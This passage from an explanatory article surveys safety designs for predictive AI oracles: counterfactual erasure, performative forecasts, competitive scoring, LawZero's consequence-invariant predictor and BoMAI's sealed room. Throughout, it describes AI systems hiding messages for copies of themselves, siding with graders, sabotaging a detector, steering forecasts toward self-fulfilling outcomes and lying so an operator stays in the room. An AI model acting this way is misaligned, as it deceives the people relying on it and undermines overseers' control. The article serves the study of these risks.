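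If other oracles are running, the message could travel further back. The AI's new, earlier arrival would fall within the horizon of an oracle that made its own two-day forecast a day earlier, giving that oracle a reason to bring the date forward again. Armstrong called this a bucket chain. It can only speed up a hostile AI that was already coming, so it has no effect unless one would arise within some oracle's horizon. A reader then asked whether two oracles running at the same time could create a hostile AI when none was coming, and the cooperation in the table is one way they could.

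Armstrong offered several partial remedies:

- Define the erasure event so that it hides the answers of every oracle whose forecast comes out within the horizon.
- Forecast only a few minutes ahead, which leaves a new AI almost no time to take over and pay the reward.
- Agree on a date that no forecast may cross, which breaks the chain for every oracle before it.
- Pay for accuracy continuously, with much more weight on early rewards, and cancel everything if people shut the oracle down. A takeover late in the period would then put a large reward at risk for a small one.

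The commenter who found the problem had considered a precaution of this kind, using only short-range oracles whose forecasts never overlap in time. This would require worldwide coordination, and people would be tempted to bend the rule to get longer forecasts, so the commenter thought nobody should use oracles with long answers at all. Wei Dai found this too categorical, because the risk depends on the alternatives and on probabilities that could be low. The same discussion produced a lighter rule, which the commenter welcomed, that oracle use should stop for $N$ days whenever a forecast with an $N$-day horizon is erased. This breaks the chain, but a future AI could still send a message back through a single oracle.

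All of these scenarios require an oracle that can predict the decisions of other very capable systems in detail, and nobody has demonstrated one. Still, they show that the counterfactual reward does not remove every incentive to manipulate, even for a perfectly myopic and perfectly causal oracle. An oracle that writes a long document about the next decade would have many opportunities for this kind of manipulation, while one that forecasts tomorrow's rainfall to the nearest millimetre would have hardly any.

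### Many oracles fit the same data

Designers would therefore like an oracle that ignores the consequences of its answers. Rubi and Johannes call such an oracle "consequence-blind". They mostly consider an oracle trained on historical records, in which its predictions never affected the outcome. An oracle that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it get identical scores on all of those examples, so the training data cannot determine which one the designers get. The article distinguishes several ways the two could differ.

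One question that training leaves open is which world the oracle predicts. It may predict the real world, including the effects of its answer, or a counterfactual world without those effects. Designers can influence this, because random erasures supply real examples of unread answers. But an oracle that describes a counterfactual world may still know that real people will read the description, and choose its words for their effect. Similarly, a person asked which of two fictional heroes would win a fight might pick the answer that impresses friends. Removing the oracle's knowledge that it exists would be safer but much harder, since it might infer this from a fact as simple as machines being able to make predictions.

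A counterfactual in which no oracle exists or could exist would also stop answers from leaking through other oracles. Nobody knows how to train for it, because the training examples would have to come from a world without oracles, and no random draw can produce one. The answers would also be less useful; forecasts from a world without AI, for instance, would be a poor guide to policies for delaying advanced AI.

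Oracles can also differ in how many predictions they optimise. One that maximised its total accuracy over all its predictions would have an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimised its total error would have an incentive to prevent further questions. Either might distort its current answer to do so. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that training produces a myopic oracle, which optimises only its current prediction, by default, but they know of no way to make this more likely or to check it. A reader asked why anyone would discuss the alternatives when oracles are obviously myopic, and was told that nothing in the training pushes towards myopia and that a myopic oracle can still cooperate with its copies.

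Oracles can also differ in timing. One may try to be accurate given the evidence it has when it answers, while another tries to be right once the result is known. If the second kind gets another chance to affect events before the result comes in, it has a reason to make its old forecast come true. Historical data contain no such chances. Finally, an oracle may reason causally or treat choices as shared. Rubi and Johannes hope that causal reasoning is the default, but a capable oracle that treats choices as shared would still behave causally on all the training examples. Of these properties, only the choice of counterfactual world has a known training method, and nobody can train the version they consider safest.

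### What experiments show about reward beyond the episode

Choosing a myopic training objective does not guarantee a myopic system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes very small tests for this. In one, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the right prediction for each was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict on the next step. In another, a program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so cooperating lowered its reward now and raised it later. The program was supposed to maximise only its present reward, so it passed if it defected.

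Standard training passed the small tests, but population-based training could fail them badly. It runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This favours learners that made their own future easier, even though the score itself hasn't changed. Some forms of Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, also failed. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its earlier actions, fixed the failures in the small tests but not in a larger simulation of content recommendation.

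The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the stretch of time beyond which training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about consequences. It may be longer than the session that the designers call an episode. For example, if a company trained several oracles and kept the ones whose forecasts had held up best over a year, it would be selecting for accuracy over that year, much as population-based training does.

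In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, Krueger later proposed running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. The results would be hard to interpret, because a model that cooperated with its future self might only be imitating far-sighted people in its training text, and a capable model might recognise the test.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models on synthetic documents to make them believe that a grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They then measured how far the models' behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences. The average shift was 33% for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86% for a version trained to exploit flaws in its reward.

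These results show that a model can learn to side with its grader, but not whether it cares about later episodes. *11 open empirical problems in reward-seeking*, a follow-up from Apollo Research, accepts that the model may want to please the grader as an end in itself or as a means to a longer-term goal, since the results fit both. It suggests testing this by changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have power over its long-term goals and checking whether its behaviour changes.

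*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar ambiguity in training versions of OpenAI's o3. The prompt hinted that an odd number would earn reward, which conflicted with the direct instructions. Later versions followed the hint more often, and the last one sometimes did so even after a warning that a person would review its reasoning. One reader argued that a model with long-term plans would not reveal itself so openly. The reply was that such a model might correctly expect no serious consequences, and the author wrote of the model's motives that "we can't tell what it is". In a reasoning excerpt that OpenAI published, a model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". That sounds myopic, but one remark is weak evidence of a settled goal.

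The 2026 essay *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* gives personal estimates for near-future models that seek reward: a 55% chance that they seek it only within the episode, 25% that they care about later episodes and hide this during training, and 20% that they care about later episodes and don't hide it. Part of the evidence for caring about later episodes comes from a model deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. It sabotaged a detector for such behaviour, although nobody would use the detector in that episode. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objects that unconditional reward-seeking of any kind is a poor explanation for the everyday behaviour of current models.

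Language models also seem to differ in which decision theory they use. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models played games such as the prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other player was to them. Some reasoned causally and defected even at 100% similarity, while others treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same move. So designers can't assume a trained model will reason causally by default.

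The 2026 essay on reward beyond the episode argues that training discourages such goals only when acting on them lowers the current score. Random erasure helps because the oracle answers before the draw that decides whether its forecast is erased. If it makes a forecast less accurate to help its copies, it loses score whenever that forecast is erased, and training can correct it. The correction is weakest for messages that appear very rarely or fit into the last digits of an otherwise accurate number.

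## Answers that change what they predict

An oracle can influence events through an ordinary number, without a hidden message or a cooperating copy, if the people who read the number act on it. Researchers call a forecast performative if publishing it changes the outcome it describes. For example, inflation forecasts affect what people buy, and crime forecasts affect where the police patrol. The experiment with 26 companies was a mild case, because each company had only one forecast that would stay correct after publication. When several forecasts would stay correct, the oracle's choice between them can decide what happens.

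### Forecasts that come true once published

Suppose an oracle publishes a probability $p$ for some event, and the event's real probability once people have read the forecast is $f(p)$. The forecast is a fixed point if it comes true once published:

$$f(p)=p.$$

Economists argued about such forecasts long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the argument back to 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions can falsify them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, as well as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied by proving that self-consistent forecasts exist if a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. The graph of $f$ must then meet the diagonal somewhere between 0 and 1, and every meeting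 point is a fixed point, where $f(p)=p$.

If people's reactions to a forecast change abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once they react. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. Some of its patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast over 70% gets these patients the care and lowers their risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves their risk at 90%, so no forecast for them is accurate.

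Perdomo proves that a forecaster can still be calibrated, meaning that forecasts match outcomes on average, including within groups of cases that testers specify in advance. The forecaster does this by choosing between forecasts at random. If the hospital's system answered 71% for about 28% of these patients and 70% for the rest, its average forecast would equal the average death rate, although checking the two groups separately would show that both forecasts were wrong. Perdomo's method finds such forecasts efficiently, however abruptly people react.

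Calibration is a weak standard here, as Perdomo also shows. For example, an event might have a 50% chance of happening if the forecast is exactly 50%, but be certain if the forecast is higher and impossible if it is lower. A system that always answers 50% would be perfectly calibrated, even though that forecast has the largest expected squared error of any.

### A bank that fails if people expect it to

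Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate the problem with a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. An invented bank with simpler numbers shows the same thing. Its risk of a run is 5% if the published forecast is 20% or less, because few savers worry. It is 99% if the forecast is 60% or more, and in between it rises in a straight line:

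$$f(p)=0.05+2.35\,(p-0.2)\qquad\text{for } 0.2<p<0.6.$$

This bank has three fixed points. A forecast of 5% leaves savers calm, so the risk stays at 5%. A forecast of 99% causes a panic that raises the risk to 99%. The third is about 31%, found by setting $f(p)=p$ on the sloping part.

Now suppose the oracle's score depends on its squared error, which is the square of $1-p$ if the run happens and the square of $p$ if it doesn't. The expected error has two parts:

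$$f(p)\,\big(1-f(p)\big)+\big(f(p)-p\big)^2.$$

The first part measures how uncertain the event is, and a forecaster can reduce it only by making the event more predictable. The second part measures how far the forecast is from the real risk, and it is zero at every fixed point.

| Published forecast | Real risk after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 31% | 31% | 0.214 |
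| 40% | 52% | 0.264 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

No forecast scores better than a 99% risk of panic, so an oracle that maximises its accuracy and understands its influence will announce that risk and cause the panic. The forecast is honest, since the risk is 99% once people have read it. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of whatever is going to happen, but squared error and other rules that treat all outcomes alike also give better scores when the outcome is closer to certain.

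*Performative Prediction* (2020), which gave the topic its name in machine learning, has terms for this difference. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the world it has brought about. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error of all forecasts when each is judged in the world it would bring about. All three fixed points are stable, but only 99% is optimal.

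A system can cause the panic even if it never considers its influence. Suppose engineers publish a forecast, see how often bank runs follow, refit the system to the results and publish again. Starting from 30%, the forecasts fall to about 28%, 25%, 17% and finally 5%. Starting from 40%, they rise to 52%, 80% and 99%. Whether they end low or high depends on whether they start below or above 31%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several forms of repeated training, as well as prediction markets, end at or near fixed points. Training this way removes the incentive to seek the most predictable outcome but doesn't guarantee a good one.

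The best-scoring forecast usually isn't a fixed point, but it is for the invented bank because the bank's risk is flat at both ends. Take an event with $f(p)=0.3+0.5p$, whose only fixed point is 60%, with an expected error of 0.24. If the oracle answers 100% instead, the real probability rises to 80% and the expected error falls to 0.20. The oracle scores best by exaggerating because this makes the event predictable enough to offset the forecast's inaccuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, and that if $f$ is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

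The most accurate forecast for the hospital is exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger extra care. The patients therefore don't get that care, and 90% of them die.

If there are only two possible outcomes and the oracle's influence is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. A designer could also influence which fixed point the oracle picks. At a fixed point, the expected score in the standard recipe is $g(p)$, so a convex $g$ that slopes downwards makes 5% the best answer to the question about the bank. But the designer then has to build in the judgement that runs are bad, and make a similar judgement for every other question. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*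 (2025) proposes scoring methods that reward correct forecasts even when the forecasts affect the outcome, but these methods work only under restrictive assumptions, one of which may be hard to justify in practice.

### What the counterfactual answer leaves out

A counterfactual oracle has no reason to cause the panic, because it earns a score only when nobody reads its forecast. If the bank's risk without a published forecast is 5%, it answers 5%. Publishing that number leaves the risk at 5%, so the answer is still correct after people read it.

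That is a lucky feature of the example. Suppose rumours have already raised the risk of the bank failing to 40% if nobody reads the forecast, while published forecasts have the same effects as before. The counterfactual oracle now answers 40%, and publishing its answer raises the risk to 52%. A regulator who published 52% as a correction would raise it to 80%. The regulator needs to know that the announcement itself could bring down the bank, but the oracle's answer leaves this out because it describes a world in which nobody was told.

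The hospital does much better with the counterfactual answer. Without a forecast, its patients would get no extra care and their risk would be 90%, so the answer is 90%. That answer gets them the extra care, which reduces their risk to 20%. Like other warnings, it is useful because people's response makes it false. When people need a forecast that will still hold after they have read it, someone or something has to deal with the fixed points.

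### Making predictors compete

One way to deal with them is to ask what would happen under each action the reader might take. A forecast usually affects the world through the reader's response, so once the question specifies the response, the forecast has little left to change. The hospital would ask for the risk with extra care and the risk without it, and then choose.

With a single predictor, this only moves the problem, because the hospital can check only the forecast for the action it takes. If the predictor honestly reports a 20% risk with extra care and a 90% risk without it, the hospital provides the care and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the predictor falsely reports that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it, and the expected squared error on the 90% forecast is only 0.09. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring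 rule can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify which ones are good.

Hudson gets round this result by scoring at least two predictors against each other. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others:

$$S_i=s(p_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(p_j),$$

where $s$ is an ordinary proper score for the action taken and $n$ is the number of predictors. The scores always add up to zero. If one predictor steers the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, everyone's accuracy improves and it gains nothing.

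With competition, a predictor also loses by lying about extra care. Suppose the hospital uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. If one predictor claims that 95% of patients would die with extra care and the other says 20%, the hospital provides the care, and 20% of the patients die. The liar's expected error is about 0.72, and the honest predictor's is 0.16. If both had told the same lie, either could have gained by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing its own report alone, the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest.

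Forecasts for actions not taken may still be wrong, though choosing at random among several acceptable actions gives the predictors a reason to forecast all of those actions honestly. Decision makers can avoid comparing every option by repeatedly splitting the options in half and asking which half is better, which takes about 20 rounds for a million options. Hudson proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones of this kind can produce the result, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce it by accident.

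In Hudson's experiments, small networks predicted which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions, and a simulated user tended to choose the actions with the best predictions. The training deliberately let the networks learn from their effect on the user's choice. With ordinary scoring, they became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, overall accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and it did so faster and more completely than taking away the incentive to manipulate when the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

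The theory assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and the experiments are very small. The proof also assumes that each predictor treats its rival's forecast as fixed when choosing its own. Two identical copies that treated their choice as shared would always tie with a score of zero, whether they lied or told the truth, so competition would give them no reason to be honest. The scheme suits the hospital better than the bank because the hospital chooses once from a known list, while the bank's thousands of savers decide separately.

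### Answering with a range

Heitzig wants oracles to predict what happens once people have read the answer. Sometimes several answers would each come true if the oracle gave them. Heitzig sees a danger in letting the oracle choose among them, because a capable system could learn to use that choice. Heitzig's oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities, and a rule written in advance completely determines that set.

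Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set $C$. Heitzig asks for the smallest set with

$$C=\{\,f(C') : C'\subseteq C\,\}.$$

Readers may narrow the answer down to any part $C'$ and act on that part alone. The equation ensures that the set contains exactly the outcomes that can result. A larger set on the right never produces fewer reactions, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest solution exists.

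For simple questions the oracle can restrict itself to a continuous range, which makes the calculation easy. It starts from the probability if it gives no answer, works out what the probability would become if it published that number, and repeats the step with each result. This works if higher forecasts never lower the real risk, and if the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions that single numbers in the range would provoke. If the bank's risk without an answer is 5%, the process stops immediately and the oracle answers 5%. If that risk is 40%, the process runs through 52% and 80% to 99%, and the oracle answers "between 40% and 99%", which gives the regulator much more information than the counterfactual answer.

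The results are less regular when readers react badly to vagueness. Heitzig gives the example of a startup that will have a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success if the oracle announces that number, and a 40% chance if it announces nothing. A wide range unsettles the founder, which pulls the chance back towards 40%. Without the restriction to a continuous range, the smallest consistent set runs from 10% to about 26% and continues as a scatter of isolated points. It leaves out the optimistic outcomes of 80% and 90% because a process that starts at 40% never reaches them.

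A second version of the rule includes every fixed point from the start. It gives 10% to 90% for the startup and 5% to 99% for the calm bank, where the first version gives a single figure of 5%. Heitzig leaves open which version is better. The oracle has no choice under either version, but the designers choose between them, and for the bank their choice determines whether the answer is reassuring or alarming. The oracle also has to predict how people would react to answers it never gives, and there are no outcomes to check those predictions against.

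### Training that never rewards consequences

Heitzig intends the set-valued rule to fit into Scientist AI, the purely predictive system that LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is developing under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Scientist AI's designers now rely mainly on restricting how it is trained. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and must also predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup. The footballer can guarantee an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly. LawZero wants a predictor that never learns to make its forecasts come true in this way.

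Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call their approach consequence-invariant training, meaning that no part of the learning signal may depend on the later effects of the model's outputs. The rule covers the score the predictor is trained to improve, the method of updating the predictor and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may favour a predictor because of what its answers caused, or because of what anyone expects or wants them to cause. For example, releasing several versions and keeping the one whose public forecasts turned out best would break the rule.

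The predictor learns instead from a fixed set of records. Software first labels each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or as something that a particular person said at a particular time. "The Earth is flat" enters the data only as a claim that somebody made, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. The purpose is to keep the system from simply imitating human writers, along with their goals. The ideal predictor is the Bayesian posterior

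$$P_n(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot\mid D_n),$$

which starts from a broad range of hypotheses $P_0$ and reweights them according to how well they explain the data $D_n$. Training penalises any departure from these probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement formally. If two futures look the same to the prior $P_0$ and share the same past, swapping them must make no difference to training. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where any published probability between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. A predictor could steer this marker without ever being wrong. But if left and right are mirror images, a consequence-invariant predictor that leans right at −3 has to lean left equally strongly at +3, so it cannot drive the marker to +5 from both sides. They point out that it can still drive the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. A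 bank run and a quiet day are hardly mirror images, so the bank case has to rely mainly on the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

### Forecasting an effect without learning to cause it

A predictor that ignored its influence altogether would be wrong about the bank. Bengio and colleagues therefore train theirs to answer questions of the form "what would the risk be if the system published 40%?" In their notation, the estimate is

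$$Q\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big),$$

where $y$ is the event, $x$ is the context and $q$ is the number that the system hypothetically publishes. The "do" marks the publication as an intervention, which can change the future but reveals nothing about the past. For 40%, a good predictor answers 52%. It gets no credit if the system later publishes a number that makes the world easier to predict.

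Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, selects which answer to publish. It searches for numbers that match what the predictor would estimate if they were published. If it finds several, it picks one by written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm, which would be 5% for the bank. As a guardrail, designers also specify a harmful event, and the scaffold withholds any answer that would raise the event's predicted probability too far above what it would be if the system published nothing. If the event is a bank run, the guardrail would block an announcement of 99%.

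The hospital case is harder because no published number would come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can then publish the number with the smallest mismatch, which here is 70%, but publishing it denies the patients extra care. If publishing nothing would also deny them that care, the guardrail would not block 70%, because publishing it makes things no worse. The scaffold would need a different criterion, which people would have to think of in advance.

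The predictor also has to answer these hypothetical questions correctly. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the predictor on questions about hypothetical interventions and on small, staged cases in which a forecast changes the outcome.

### What the theorem bounds

Training may still produce a predictor that steers even after the reward for steering is removed, because very different oracles can fit the same historical data. Bengio and colleagues respond by trying to show that dangerous oracles are rare.

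They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event above a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The ideal posterior $P_n$ serves as the judge of how likely the harm is. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far each is from the ideal. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

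$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the share in each band after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all the bands cannot be larger. The bound's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether the initial share and the multiplier are really small.

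The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. This is only an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small almost entirely because of that assumption. A single flaw, such as underrating slow emotional harm, could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would then be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous errors might line up with directions in which the loss hardly changes, which would weaken their estimate.

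$R_{\text{shell}}$ is also hard to measure. Almost every random network predicts badly, so a researcher would have to sample an impractical number to find any in the low-loss bands where training is supposed to end. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the assumption, but they agree that finding none would not establish it.

Consequence-invariance supports the claim that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. If nothing in training rewards steering, training can favour a dangerous predictor only because of some other feature it happens to have. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a bound on $C_{\text{bad}}$ rather than proving one. Outsiders also can't easily verify from a predictor's behaviour that its training met the formal requirement.

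The wider safety case also requires the ideal posterior to be safe when the guardrail uses it, though many individually acceptable answers might add up to serious harm. The prior and the data must be free of deliberate manipulation. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, or groups of interacting predictors. LawZero's announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

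### The objections Bengio and colleagues answer

One objection, known as instrumental convergence, is that even the goal of accuracy could lead a capable system to seek power. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training gives the predictor no such incentive. It never receives the results of its own answers during a training run, and it keeps no memory from one question to the next. Engineers may add observed results to the data for a later predictor, but the current one gains nothing by influencing them. This is a good reply to the claim that training would reward power-seeking. It does not rule out a predictor that acquires that goal by accident, though they argue that such predictors would be rare.

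A related worry is that a predictor's sensible-looking answers might omit information it has and conceal a plan. The design includes an "explainer", which proposes the intermediate statements behind a prediction in ordinary language. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement and uses those estimates to reach its final answer. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should therefore produce inconsistencies that training penalises. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may represent things that it cannot express in words.

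Nobody can compute the ideal posterior exactly, and real data are limited. The researchers argue that approximation makes the predictor less accurate but doesn't give it a reason to steer the world, and that the scaffold should withhold answers when uncertainty is high. They answer the objection that useful systems have to act, search and run experiments by saying the scaffold can do those things while the predictor only estimates probabilities. This keeps the predictor's training clean, but much of the danger may move into the scaffold, whose safety they leave to later work.

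### Compared with random erasure

Random erasure and consequence-invariant training remove different things from the learning signal. A counterfactual oracle keeps learning from new events while people use it, but only from events that its answer could not have affected through a reader. LawZero's predictor learns from a fixed record, so events after its release can affect training only when engineers train a successor. That record may include the effects of earlier forecasts, but these are past events that the new predictor can explain but not change.

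Erasure loses some answers and slows learning, and the answers that people do read describe a world in which nobody reads them. Consequence-invariant training loses no answers and allows questions about what publication would do. But engineers have to give up learning from live results within a training run and choosing between versions by their record in use. They also have to label an enormous dataset by source and start from a random network, because the safety case doesn't cover a predictor built from an existing language model.

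Erasure produces real cases in which nobody read the forecast, so designers can check the oracle's answers against what happened. Consequence-invariant training has no such check on a predictor's hypothetical answers before its release. A developer could combine the two approaches by hiding a random share of the predictor's answers and adding the outcomes of both hidden and published answers to the next dataset. Because chance alone would decide which forecasts people saw, the next predictor could learn from the difference between the two groups how much publishing a forecast changes the result.

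## The sealed room: reward that ends when the door opens

Random erasure and consequence-invariant training both prevent readers' reactions from rewarding the system. In BoMAI, by contrast, a person reads everything the system writes and immediately decides its reward. Cohen and colleagues try to make this safe by sealing that person in a room with the computer until the reward is final.

### One episode, in order

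The operator enters the room and starts an episode, which locks the only door. While the door is closed, no information can leave. The agent prints text on a screen, up to a fixed length, and the operator reads it and types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. This exchange repeats for a set number of timesteps. The computer has no connection to the outside, and its operating system is formally verified, meaning that engineers have mathematically proved that it behaves as specified.

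The operator can leave early by pressing a button. Before the door opens, the system fills in the rest of the episode with blank replies and a reward of 0 for every remaining timestep. Each episode has a time limit, and the next one begins only when an operator returns and starts it. BoMAI learns from earlier episodes, but it chooses its actions only to earn reward in the current one.

The argument that such an agent has no use for power outside the room has four steps:

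1. The agent chooses its actions only to increase its reward for the current episode.
2. Nothing it does can reach the outside world until the operator leaves, and leaving ends the episode.
3. By then, every reward for that episode is final.
4. So no change to the outside world, however large, can increase the reward the agent is working for.

### Ten timesteps

Suppose an episode has ten timesteps and honest work earns a reward of 0.7 at each. If the operator leaves after the fourth, the agent loses the last six rewards. The table compares four plans using invented numbers.

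| Plan | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 for ten timesteps | 7.0 |
| Win the operator's favour inside the room | 0.5 for two timesteps, then 0.9 for eight | 8.2 |
| Persuade the operator to leave after timestep four and release the AI | 0.7 for four timesteps, then 0 for six | 2.8 |
| Honest work, plus instructions that the operator will carry out later | 0.7 for ten timesteps | 7.0 |

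The release plan earns 2.8 even if it is certain to work and gives the agent control of the world for a million years. Even if the operator gave perfect rewards before leaving, the release plan would earn only 4. The plan to win the operator's favour earns more than honest work because its rewards come before the door opens, so the design does not discourage it.

The last plan earns BoMAI as much reward as honest work, so BoMAI has no reason to include the instructions or leave them out, and its algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily. Honest work earns more if the instructions take up space that useful text could have filled, or if they make the operator suspicious. An unambitious agent is therefore indifferent to the outside world, which is weaker than a preference for leaving it alone.

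*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the 2019 forum post in which Cohen presented the design, originally called the agent "benign". Wei Dai objected that such an agent would still manipulate its operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could, and later versions use "unambitious".

### The diagram

In the causal diagram for this set-up, the room can affect the outside world only between episodes. An action in episode $i$ can therefore influence a reward by way of the outside world only along a path like this:

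$$\text{action}_i \to \text{room}_i \to \text{outside world} \to \text{room}_{i+1} \to \text{reward}_{i+1}.$$

The path ends at a reward in the next episode, which the agent isn't trying to increase. The agent would have an incentive to control the outside world only if a path led out through the door and back to a reward in episode $i$, and there is no such path. A shorter path runs from the action through the room to the current reward, which gives the agent its reason to do the task.

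The outside world does affect the current reward. An operator who has slept badly or just read a textbook will judge the same answer differently. But those events happened before the door locked, so the agent's present actions cannot change them.

Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists. The safety argument allows for this, but it requires the agent's world-model to match the diagram of what can affect its reward. An agent might instead conclude that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues need a separate theorem to deal with this possibility.

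### Why the operator is there

The operator is in the room because nobody knows how to write a program that can grade an argument or a research agenda. Cohen and colleagues state that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure". For simpler tasks, a program could give the rewards and the room could be empty. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen suggests an agent that prints amino acid sequences. A machine would make each protein, measure some property of it and reward the agent based on the result.

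The four-step argument works the same way with a program as with a person, since it depends only on the room's walls and the order of events. It is equally strong whether the operator is vigilant or gullible, although a gullible operator might still carry a harmful idea out of the room.

Setting the remaining rewards to zero when the operator leaves gives the agent a reason to keep the operator inside. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent gets more reward by answering no, because an operator who hears "yes" will leave. With six timesteps left, each worth 0.7 in reward, the agent would lose 4.2 by telling the truth.

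Wei Dai later suggested a partial remedy in which the operator gives a single reward for the whole episode. Cohen agreed that the design allows this and that giving the reward could also end the episode. A sick operator could then enter a reward of 1 and go straight to hospital, and the agent would lose nothing by having told the truth. The published versions still have a reward at every timestep.

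### How BoMAI learns and plans

BoMAI begins with a huge collection of world-models. Each one gives the probability of every possible reply and reward, based on everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. A world-model $\nu$ starts with a prior weight $w(\nu)$, and Bayes' rule updates the weight after a history $h$:

$$w(\nu\mid h)=\frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(h)},$$

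where $P_\nu(h)$ is the probability that the model gave to that history.

Suppose there are only two models. Model A has a weight of 0.6 and predicts a 50% chance that an answer with a worked example will earn a high reward. Model B has a weight of 0.4 and predicts a 90% chance. If the answer earns a high reward, multiplying each model's weight by its prediction gives 0.30 for A and 0.36 for B, so B becomes more probable, at about 55%.

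At the start of each episode, BoMAI takes the most probable model and finds the policy that would earn the most reward in that episode if the model were true. It ignores the other models, even when the leading one has a probability of only 55%. AIXI, by contrast, averages over all its models. This simplifies the safety question for BoMAI, because only the leading model has to give it no reason to seek power outside the room.

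A commenter on the forum post asked whether the agent in episode 117 could trade rewards with itself in episodes 116 and 118, much as copies of an oracle might cooperate without communicating. Cohen replied that BoMAI uses causal decision theory, so it gains nothing by reasoning about what its other selves would do. BoMAI's algorithm specifies this way of reasoning, whereas designers of a trained oracle can only hope the oracle learns it. A practical version of BoMAI could lose that advantage if it learned how to plan instead of following the algorithm.

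### When the mentor takes over

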